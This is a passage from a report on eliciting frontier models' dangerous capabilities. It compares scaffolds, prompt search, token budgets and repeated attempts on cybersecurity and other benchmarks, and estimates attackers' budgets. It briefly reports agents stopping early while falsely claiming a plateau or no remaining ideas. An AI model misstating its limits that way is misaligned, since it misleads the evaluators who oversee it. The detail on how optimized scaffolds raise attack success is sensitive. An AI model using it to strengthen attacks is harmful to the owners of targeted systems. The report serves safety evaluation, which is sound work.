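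In the wider leaderboard data, which covered 18 models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, after controlling for price and benchmark. Most specialized scaffolds raised accuracy compared with one general-purpose scaffold, but some models scored lower with them. The comparison depends heavily on that baseline, and developers may have overfitted the specialized scaffolds to their benchmarks.

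### Tasks that the best scaffold misses

A model can solve some tasks with a low-scoring scaffold that it fails with a better one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, one successful attack may be enough to change a decision, and an evaluator who runs only the scaffold with the best average could miss that attack.

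In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran a mid-range model, alias2-mini, in four scaffolds on 33 capture-the-flag security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The two best scaffolds solved 15 puzzles each, and the others solved 10 and 7. Together, the four solved 17. The two extra puzzles came from the scaffold that solved 10, a minimal program of 1,344 lines. It took 1.5 minutes on one and 3.5 minutes on the other, while both leading scaffolds hit the time limits of 30 minutes and two hours.

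When the four scaffolds worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19 puzzles for $5,480. Of the two scaffolds that did best alone, one cost $5,122, but the other solved 15 puzzles for $1,713.

This evidence is suggestive but calls for some caution. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics, and they had tuned the minimal scaffold on training puzzles from the same benchmark. The combined total also counts four attempts at each puzzle, while each scaffold alone had one, so running the best scaffold four times might also have found some of the extra solutions.

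### Which parts of a scaffold help

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* ("harness" means scaffold), Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the gains come from. Their program started with GPT-5.4 and a single tool for running commands. In each of ten rounds, it ran the agent at least twice on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. A model then analyzed the transcripts, edited the scaffold, and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The program reversed edits that didn't produce the predicted fixes. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in about 32 hours.

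The researchers then added each new component to the original scaffold separately. A memory containing 12 lessons from earlier failures raised the score by 5.6 points, better tools by 3.3, and a program that made the agent check its work before finishing by 2.2. The new system prompt, 79 lines of general advice, lowered the score by 2.3 points. The separate gains add up to more than the full scaffold's 7.3 points because several components prompted the same checks and used up the agent's limited steps.

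The system prompt result is weak evidence against prompt search because the 2.3-point drop is only about two tasks out of 89. The prompt had also evolved alongside the tools and memory that this test removed, and Lin and colleagues say its advice depended on them. Two methods that optimized only text from the start had mixed results, at 68.9% and 72.3%.

The overall gain may also overstate the improvement on new tasks, because the program searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the search, the evolved scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%.

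*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) kept the practice and test tasks separate. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote a scaffold for the weaker gpt-5-mini after studying its attempts at about 20 practice tasks per domain. Across 13 test sets in software, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, gpt-5-mini averaged 66.2% with the new scaffolds and 59.3% with a hand-designed one. OPRO, which optimizes only the prompt, averaged 59.0%. OPRO did much better than the hand-designed scaffold on one set of programming problems (71% against 62%) and much worse on a set of data-cleaning tasks (19% against 43%). The optimizer's quality also mattered, since scaffolds rewritten by gpt-5-mini itself failed to beat hand-designed ones in most domains.

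Both experiments support including tools and memory in the search, as well as wording. Wording may still be important, since the successful scaffolds also included new prompts, and OPRO revises prompts using scores without information about what went wrong.

### Agents that stop too early

A scaffold can also raise the score by keeping an agent working. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out what kind of poem a hidden judge preferred, with a budget of up to 10,000 of the judge's ratings. The agent used a smaller share of larger budgets. Two changes, neither specific to poetry, roughly doubled its final score. One added a note to the prompt saying that high scores were possible, with general advice on how to search. The other replaced the agent with a fresh copy, given a summary of the work so far, whenever it tried to submit an answer.

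Telling the agent to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually claimed it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, though on average it had used less than half its budget. The one-sentence note about high scores helped GPT-5.5 even more, tripling its score when 1,000 ratings were available. An evaluator therefore can't take an agent's decision to stop as evidence that it has reached its limit. These results come from one unusual kind of task, in which the agent receives a score after every attempt and can keep improving its answer.

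### Cases where the scaffold hardly matters

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. The comparison used time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR resampled the results many times. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex did so in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

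This is the same combination of Claude Code and Opus 4.5 that nearly doubled the original CORE-Bench score. METR's simple scaffold already worked well with Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, whereas CORE-Agent did not work well with it on CORE-Bench. METR also points out that companies design products such as Claude Code and Codex for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was present.

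Coding agents show a similar pattern. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold. The choice of scaffold can therefore determine how many attempts an evaluator can afford, even when it has little effect on the success rate.

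Some reported differences may be mostly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by 27 points across four scaffolds. But when the researchers repeated one of their Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests unchanged, the score went from 73% to 87%. Comparing the best and worst of several noisy scores also exaggerates the gap. If four scaffolds are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 8 points, the highest and lowest will differ by about 16 points on average.

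### Is the gap shrinking?

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range is hard to interpret because it mixes two models. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) note that the reported results for a scaffold of roughly 100 lines are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ.

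Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. A fairer measure is the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best one eliminates. That share is 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 of 66.4 points) and 16% for the Opus models (4.4 of 26.8), so the gap has still shrunk, but only by about half. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro.

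Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held among Anthropic's models on the easier GAIA questions, where the spread fell from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the spreads for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. The scaffold may stop mattering once a task is well within a model's abilities, but still matter when the task is near the limit of those abilities. Dangerous-capability evaluations often involve tasks near that limit.

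The evidence that the gap is shrinking is stronger for prompt wording than for scaffolds. In the HELM study, o3 Mini gained less than the other models, which is consistent with the null result in *Compile as Hypothesis*. For scaffolds, models released in 2026 still showed gaps of 28 and 44 points, so it is unsafe to assume that progress has closed the gap.

### Why there is no single correction factor

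The table below gives changes in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Tasks | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 | 195 agent tasks | Tools, prompts and a choice among eight actions | 30 → 38 (+8, not significant) |
| Aali and colleagues | Six models | Seven benchmarks | Request to reason, then 13 to 16 optimizer trials | 60.5 → 66.3 (+5.8) |
| *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* | Opus 4.5 | Original CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 42 → 78 (+36) |
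| Nadgir and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 39 corrected tasks | CORE-Agent to Codex CLI | 51.3 → 94.9 (+43.6) |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 39 corrected tasks | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 100 → 92.3 (−7.7) |
| Starace | Opus 4.7 | 86 harder GAIA questions | Worst to best of three scaffolds | 56 → 84 (+28) |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | 33 security puzzles | Best single scaffold to four sharing findings | 45.5 → 57.6 (+12.1) |
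| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 89 tasks, also used in the search | Ten rounds of scaffold search | 69.7 → 77.0 (+7.3) |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 500 tasks not used in the search | The same evolved scaffold | 75.2 → 75.6 (+0.4) |
| Hao and colleagues | gpt-5-mini | 13 held-out test sets | Scaffold search on about 20 tasks per domain | 59.3 → 66.2 (+6.9) |
| Vats and Golev | Several models | Coding tasks | Choice of scaffold | Differences of 0 to 8 |
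| METR, 2026 | Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | METR's time-horizon tasks | General scaffolds to Claude Code or Codex | No clear difference |

The average of these gains would be a poor correction to add to every measured score, because each gain depends on its starting point. The 44-point gain for GPT-5.4 reflects how badly CORE-Agent suited that model. An evaluator who had started with Codex CLI could have gained at most five points on the same tasks, and one who moved Opus 4.6 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code would have lost almost eight.

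The studies also measure different things. Starace's figure is the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, while Hao and colleagues report the improvement over one baseline. Some gains were measured on held-out tasks and others on the tasks used in the search. The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the starting score. A rise from 0% to 5% on a hard attack may mean the model has a new ability, whereas a rise from 70% to 75% may only mean it is more reliable.

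Even a perfectly accurate average gain would include only the part of the elicitation gap that the researchers managed to close. An evaluator who added that average to a score would still have no estimate of the rest.

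## Is the same money better spent on prompt search or on longer and repeated attempts?

An evaluator can spend a fixed sum in four ways: searching for a better prompt, searching for a better scaffold, allowing more tokens per attempt, or making more attempts. Most of the studies in the previous section changed the prompt or the scaffold and kept the rest the same, so they don't show whether longer or repeated attempts would have raised the score more for the same money.

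Repeated attempts make a good yardstick because they require no skill. Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A budget of B dollars pays for B/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(B/c).

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) proves that the most cost-effective method is the one with the lowest log failure probability per dollar, ln(1 − p)/c, where p is an attempt's chance of success and c is its cost. Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, and a long one costs $3 and succeeds 25% of the time. Spending $30 on short attempts produces at least one success 96% of the time, compared with 94% for long attempts. If the long attempt succeeded 30% of the time, long attempts would be the better choice, at 97%.

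Prompt search adds a fixed cost. Suppose an evaluator has $3,000 for 100 tasks, each attempt costs $1, and the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts at every task. Without a search, the evaluator can make 30 attempts per task and will see at least one success on about 79% of tasks. A search that costs $1,000 leaves 20 attempts per task, so it beats spending everything on attempts only if it raises the success rate per attempt above 7.4%.

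That is a low hurdle, but the calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success. In practice, some tasks have a fair chance and others have almost none. Repeated attempts soon solve the easier tasks, and the score then levels off. Where p is zero, more attempts won't help, and the evaluator has to change something else.

### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared five ways to improve the puzzle-solving agent described earlier. Each had a budget of eight hours on an H100 chip, or less than $36. The researchers ruled out help from people or stronger models, so the agent could learn only from its own attempts.

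| Strategy | How it works | What eight GPU-hours bought |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent starts the same puzzle afresh | 33 attempts per puzzle, of 20 rounds each |
| Longer attempts | The agent gets more rounds per attempt | 5 attempts per puzzle, of 50 rounds each |
| Prompt refinement | After each failure, the model rewrites the prompt for that puzzle | 15 attempts per puzzle, each with a new prompt |
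| Self-training | The researchers fine-tune the model on its own successes at the development puzzles | Training, then up to 3 attempts per puzzle |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the agent's workflow, guided by scores on the development puzzles | A few redesigns, then up to 3 attempts per puzzle |

With one attempt and the original setup, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles. Prompt refinement did best, raising the score by more than 40% in relative terms to above 81%, or at least eight more puzzles.

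That headline figure compares a single attempt with as many as 15, so much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Prompt refinement still did better in the fairer comparison, against plain repeated attempts on the same budget, even though each refined attempt used about twice as much of the budget as a plain one. Wei and colleagues conclude that a pass@k score from plain attempts understates what an attacker could achieve. However, the result comes from one fairly weak model and only 36 puzzles, so each puzzle changes the score by almost three percentage points.

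In the transcripts, the agent often repeated the same command without making progress, and extra rounds just gave it more time to do so. This suggests that refinement helped because the model had to name one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try instead.

None of the five strategies searches for one reusable prompt, as GEPA does. Workflow refinement comes closest, but each round took about two GPU-hours to score the workflows and only 0.06 to write a new one, so eight GPU-hours allowed only about three rounds. The comparison also counts all the compute spent on preparation against a single set of 36 puzzles, so preparation might be a better use of compute for an attacker with hundreds of targets.

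Whether the target allows retries matters even more, because prompt refinement needs the target to reset after each failure. Wei and colleagues use "stateful" for targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as the login page that locks the account. They score these by pass@1, because the attacker gets only one try.

On such targets, longer attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds, which used only 2.5 of the eight GPU-hours. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test. Both self-training and workflow refinement raised the single-attempt score, but the largest gains in the study required retries. An evaluation that reports only pass@k may therefore overstate the risk to targets that can't be retried, and one that reports only pass@1 understates the risk to targets that can.

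*The “Bubble” of Risk* recommends plotting performance against cost for each strategy, so that an evaluator can see which one is best for any budget.

### When more attempts stop helping

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts with scaffold search on a larger scale, using four openly available models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B). The targets came from a collection of university-level security puzzles, 33 simulated break-ins, and 40 real software flaws in two versions. The "one-day" version treats the flaw as publicly known, and the "zero-day" version does not.

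The researchers first ran a minimal agent 16 times on each target. They then ran CyberEvolver, a program that rewrites the agent's scaffold after failures, for up to 16 rollouts per target. The scores below are averages over the 16 combinations of model and test set.

| Method | Targets solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4% |
| Four attempts | 28.0% |
| 16 attempts | 29.5% |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts | 43.0% |

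Before rounding, attempts 5 through 16 added 1.4 points, while CyberEvolver beat the 16-attempt score by 13.6 points. An evaluator who saw the score level off over repeated attempts might have concluded that the models could solve no more than about 30% of the targets.

CyberEvolver's advantage was largest where repeated attempts had almost stopped helping. On the one-day flaws, going from four to sixteen plain attempts added 3.6 points, and CyberEvolver's lead was 6.9 points. On the other three test sets, the extra attempts added only 0.7 points on average, and the lead was 15.8 points.

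Counting only rollouts leaves out some of CyberEvolver's costs. After each failure, a model summarizes the transcript, diagnoses the problem and estimates how far the agent got. Creating each new version of the scaffold then takes four more model calls, which can change the prompts, how the agent sees command output and the notes it can consult. A full search creates 15 new versions, so it makes 60 of these calls in addition to the summaries and diagnoses.

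Even so, Fan and colleagues report that CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens in total than the 16 plain attempts. Part of that saving probably arises because CyberEvolver stops as soon as it solves a target, whereas the plain agent made all 16 attempts. Anyone with a verifier could stop plain attempts at the first success too.

The starting scaffold was deliberately minimal, which left plenty of room for improvement, and single agents had at most 30 steps per attempt. The plateau at four attempts therefore applies to short attempts with a simple scaffold. CyberEvolver's score was still rising when it reached its limit of 16 rollouts.

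ACE, another self-improvement method, builds a written playbook from its experience on many targets. With four attempts per target, it did worse than four plain attempts in 9 of the 16 combinations. The researchers then gave Kimi-K2.5 a separate ACE playbook and 16 attempts for each target. Compared with 16 plain attempts, ACE did better on the puzzles (43.2% against 39.6%) and the zero-day flaws (27.5% against 20.0%), but worse on the simulated break-ins (54.5% against 60.6%).

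Plain sampling has also outperformed more elaborate methods outside cybersecurity. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that repeated sampling beat *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, two methods in which a model criticizes its own work and tries again, at the same token budget. Dong and Shigida found that independent attempts at 216 competitive programming problems gave better accuracy for the money than an agent that reasons over many steps, across models and levels of difficulty.

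These results may differ because failed attempts reveal more in some tasks than in others. A security target responds to every command, so a failed attempt reveals something new about it. A failed attempt at a self-contained programming problem reveals less, and a small model may be poor at diagnosing its own mistakes. If this explanation is right, evaluators should expect refinement to help more when the environment gives detailed feedback and a strong model revises the prompt.

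### How far longer attempts go

The attempts in both cybersecurity studies were short by current standards. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold, a version of ReAct. When the transcript grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgment. The researchers made five attempts at each task in each condition, and added existing data from two cybersecurity tests that covered a partly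 different set of models.

The table shows the average gain across models from raising the token limit above the highest limit in common use. K stands for thousand and M for million.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit → limit tested | Gain in points | Still rising at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software tasks | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | Some models |
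| FrontierMath | 12 mathematics problems | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | Some models |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 medical conversations | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 security puzzles | 50M tested | Not calculated | All ten models |
| The Last Ones | One 32-step network attack | 100M tested | Not calculated | Three of five models |

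The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

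The threshold for "still rising" in the last column is low. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the final doubling of the budget and counted a curve as rising if the slope was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling. On the security puzzles, where each model made 355 attempts, two successes during that final doubling would be enough.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the Institute's cybersecurity puzzles only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

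The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, needs an even larger token budget. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

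A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it, across 78 security puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A model that fails every long task under a small limit may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

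The token limit also changes the estimated time horizon. At a success rate of 80%, rather than the 50% METR uses, AISI estimates that the strongest models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

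Newer models gain more from a larger budget. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models mainly solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens. A budget that was enough for last year's model to reach its plateau may therefore be too small for this year's model, even on the same tasks.

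Extra tokens do not help every model. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 leveled off early and Claude Mythos Preview near the top, both within 100 million tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On the harder Zero Energy network, which both Astra models solved, AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

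### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt or split them among ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalyzing their existing runs. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success, and the total budget at which ten attempts overtook one.

| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten attempts ahead from |
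|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Hard) | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M tokens |

On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools in a persistent environment, splitting a smaller budget across several attempts would have lowered the score, because no single attempt would have got far enough. Attempts on the question-answering benchmarks can be much shorter. HealthBench, the clearest case, gained almost nothing from longer attempts but 28 points from more attempts, on a measure that counts an answer as a success if it scores above the median.

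These figures assume that someone can tell which of the ten attempts succeeded. In a security puzzle, capturing the flag confirms success. But an amateur with ten different answers to a medical or biological question may not know which is right, so a pass@10 score would overstate what that person could do.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. The analysis left out both cybersecurity tests, so it does not show how best to divide the budget for a network attack.

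For those tasks, the security company Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular plotted it against attempt length on difficult challenges. The cost per success was high when attempts were too short to succeed, fell as they lengthened, and rose again once the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that failed anyway. When successes are rare, choosing the length with the lowest cost per success gives almost the same answer as Dong and Shigida's rule.

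The attempt length with the lowest cost per success suits an attacker who wants many successes and doesn't care which targets they compromise. It is less suitable for estimating the upper bound of a model's ability. A task that takes 40 million tokens to solve will go unsolved at a limit of 10 million, even if that limit gives the lowest cost per success over the whole set. An evaluator estimating the upper bound therefore has to run some attempts well past the cheapest length.

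*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to decide during a run whether to continue the current attempt or start an independent one. The method estimates which use of the next tokens would improve the result more.

### Does a better prompt raise the whole curve?

Suppose an evaluator plots the score against tokens per attempt, and then finds a better prompt. If the prompt only helps the agent avoid some early mistakes, the score will rise at small budgets, but the gap between the two prompts will close as the budget grows. If the prompt enables the agent to solve tasks it would otherwise never solve, the whole curve will rise, including its plateau.

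The value of prompt search depends on whether the better prompt still helps at large token budgets. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens added 11.7 points, or about 3.5 per doubling. At that rate, a prompt that raised scores by 7 points at every token budget would help as much as quadrupling the tokens, but one that helped only at small budgets would add nothing at 10 million tokens.

Some evidence supports each pattern. CyberEvolver's revised scaffolds solved targets that 16 plain attempts had missed, so they raised the plateau as well as the first-attempt score. However, that plateau was measured over the number of attempts, and each attempt was short.

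Self-training in the Princeton study shows that a higher single-attempt score does not guarantee a higher score with many attempts. Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model for 5 passes over its successful transcripts and another for 10. The 5-pass version beat the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. The 10-pass version had a higher single-attempt score on the development puzzles, but its answers became less varied and its score with many attempts fell. An optimized prompt could have the same drawback if it steers every attempt toward one approach, though the study did not test this. An evaluator who selects prompts by pass@1 and then reports pass@10 would need to run the original prompt ten times as well to notice the problem.

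A prompt can also affect how much of its budget an agent uses, as in the poetry experiments described earlier. The token study may show the same problem. When the models received no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Most of the runs therefore ended with tokens to spare, so a larger limit could not have changed them, though a prompt that produced a new idea might have.

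A plateau therefore shows only that one kind of spending has stopped helping while everything else stays fixed. Prompt search also plateaus. In *CEPO* (2026), which optimizes prompts for a group of cooperating agents, extending the search from three iterations per phase to four lowered accuracy from 61.0 to 58.6, so stopping at three would look reasonable. A rival optimizer had reached only 57.4 at almost the same cost, and an evaluator who used only that one would have settled for a lower plateau.

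The evaluator can combine the two kinds of spending, because long and repeated attempts produce transcripts that an optimizer can learn from. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent reads a collection of transcripts and rewrites the prompt in a single pass, with no further rollouts. The pass cost about $1.60, and the resulting prompts matched or beat those from search-based optimizers on four agent benchmarks. That is far less than the cost of a set of 50-million-token attempts, and the evaluator can test the new prompt on the tasks where results with the old one have stopped improving.

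The evidence lacks an experiment that varies both prompts and token budgets on frontier models. McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold and say that some of the plateaus may depend on it. AISI could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The Princeton study used a 32-billion-parameter model with short attempts, and CyberEvolver used open models. None of these studies compared an optimized prompt with an ordinary one on a frontier model at 10 million tokens or more.

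A basic version of that experiment would be affordable. Testing two prompts with five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would take 710 runs and cost about $7,100 at the Institute's average of $10 per run. Each run records when the agent succeeded, so the same data would give the scores at every smaller budget.

Finding the optimized prompt is the harder part, because at the same price per run, the 3,000-rollout search from the earlier example would cost about four times as much as this whole experiment. An evaluator could save money by searching with short attempts and using the winning prompt in long ones, but short attempts favor prompts that help the agent early, which may not be the ones that help it most after 10 million tokens.

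## How much could a malicious actor spend on optimization?

At $10 per rollout, a 3,000-rollout search costs $30,000. Few hobbyists would pay that much, but a criminal gang could cover it with about half of one typical ransom. The size of the search an evaluator has to worry about therefore depends on the attacker.

### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). RAND designed the levels for attempts to steal an AI model's weights, but defined them in general terms, by the people, skill, time and money devoted to one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

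| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations |
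| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money but already have access to the organization.

The definitions leave open whether the budget covers wages. This matters most at OC4, where $10 million is $100,000 per person for the year. If the budget had to cover wages, little would remain for computing.

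### How the levels compare with real money

Ransomware gangs easily qualify as OC3 actors. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the blockchain research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million. The median payment was $59,565, up from $12,738 a year earlier. One median payment is almost six times an OC2 budget, and 17 would cover an OC3 budget. Gangs can't spend all of this on AI, since they also pay for hosting, money laundering and access to victims' networks.

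Prices for exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) suggest how much a successful search could be worth. SecurityWeek reported that the broker Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million, compared with public offers of up to $2.5 million from Zerodium and $3 million from Crowdfense. Crowdfense later raised its offer for iPhone zero-days to between $5 million and $7 million, according to 9to5Mac. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* puts the total budget of Crowdfense's 2024 program at $30 million.

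These are offers, and actual sales may be much lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats brokers' price lists as weak evidence for this reason. In one sale it accepts, the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for unlocking an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. That would use up nearly all of an OC3 budget, although the US National Security Agency has warned that some of the largest Russia-based ransomware groups could afford zero-days, according to CPO Magazine.

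Market prices also limit what an attacker would sensibly spend on a search. An attacker who can buy an exploit for $900,000 has little reason to spend $2 million trying to get a model to find a similar one. The limit is far lower for ordinary break-ins. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures cited by The Record. A $30,000 search would have to replace about 70 purchases at the 2026 price to pay for itself.

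Terrorist groups have less predictable budgets. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent tens of millions of dollars over several years on weapons of mass destruction, according to Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018). That total exceeds even the OC4 budget, though the comparison is loose because RAND's levels describe single operations. An evaluation that capped terrorist spending at $1 million would have underestimated this group.

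State programs are larger still. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations. It also cites a US Defense Department cyber budget of at least $3.7 billion in 2020. North Korea can also recoup its spending through theft. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate that the country's hackers took about $2 billion in 2025.

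The budget for one operation understates the resources a state can use in it, because states build tools once and reuse them. RAND makes this point about exploits, and it applies equally to prompts and scaffolds. If North Korea put 1% of the lower estimate into improving AI agents, it would have $4 million for scaffolds that every later operation could use.

### What a rollout costs

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured the cost of attempts at security puzzles. They ran a simple agent three times on each of the 39 puzzles in Cybench, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. Dividing their totals by the 117 attempts gives the price of a rollout:

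| Model | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $42.47 | $0.36 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $48.88 | $0.42 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $94.58 | $0.81 | 76.2% | $1.06 |

The paper's costs per solved puzzle are three times as high as those in the last column ($1.16 for GPT-5.5) because Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three passes by the average number of puzzles solved in one pass. Both figures cover only the model's tokens, not servers or staff.

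Harder tasks cost more. For example, AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost $10 on average, and the attack on Zero Energy cost $50. Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds per attempt and paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

AISI's figures also give a rough price for tokens. The average attempt cost $10 and used at most 50 million tokens, or at most about 5 million tokens per dollar. No attempt cost more than $60, so any that used the full 50 million got at least 0.8 million tokens per dollar.

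### The share that goes to optimization

Public sources don't say how attackers divide their money between improving an agent and using it, but simple arithmetic limits the share that would make sense. Suppose an attacker has a budget B, many similar targets, and an agent that succeeds with probability p at a cost of c per attempt. Spending everything on attacks yields pB/c successes on average. Spending F on a search that raises the probability to p′ leaves p′(B − F)/c. The search is worthwhile only if

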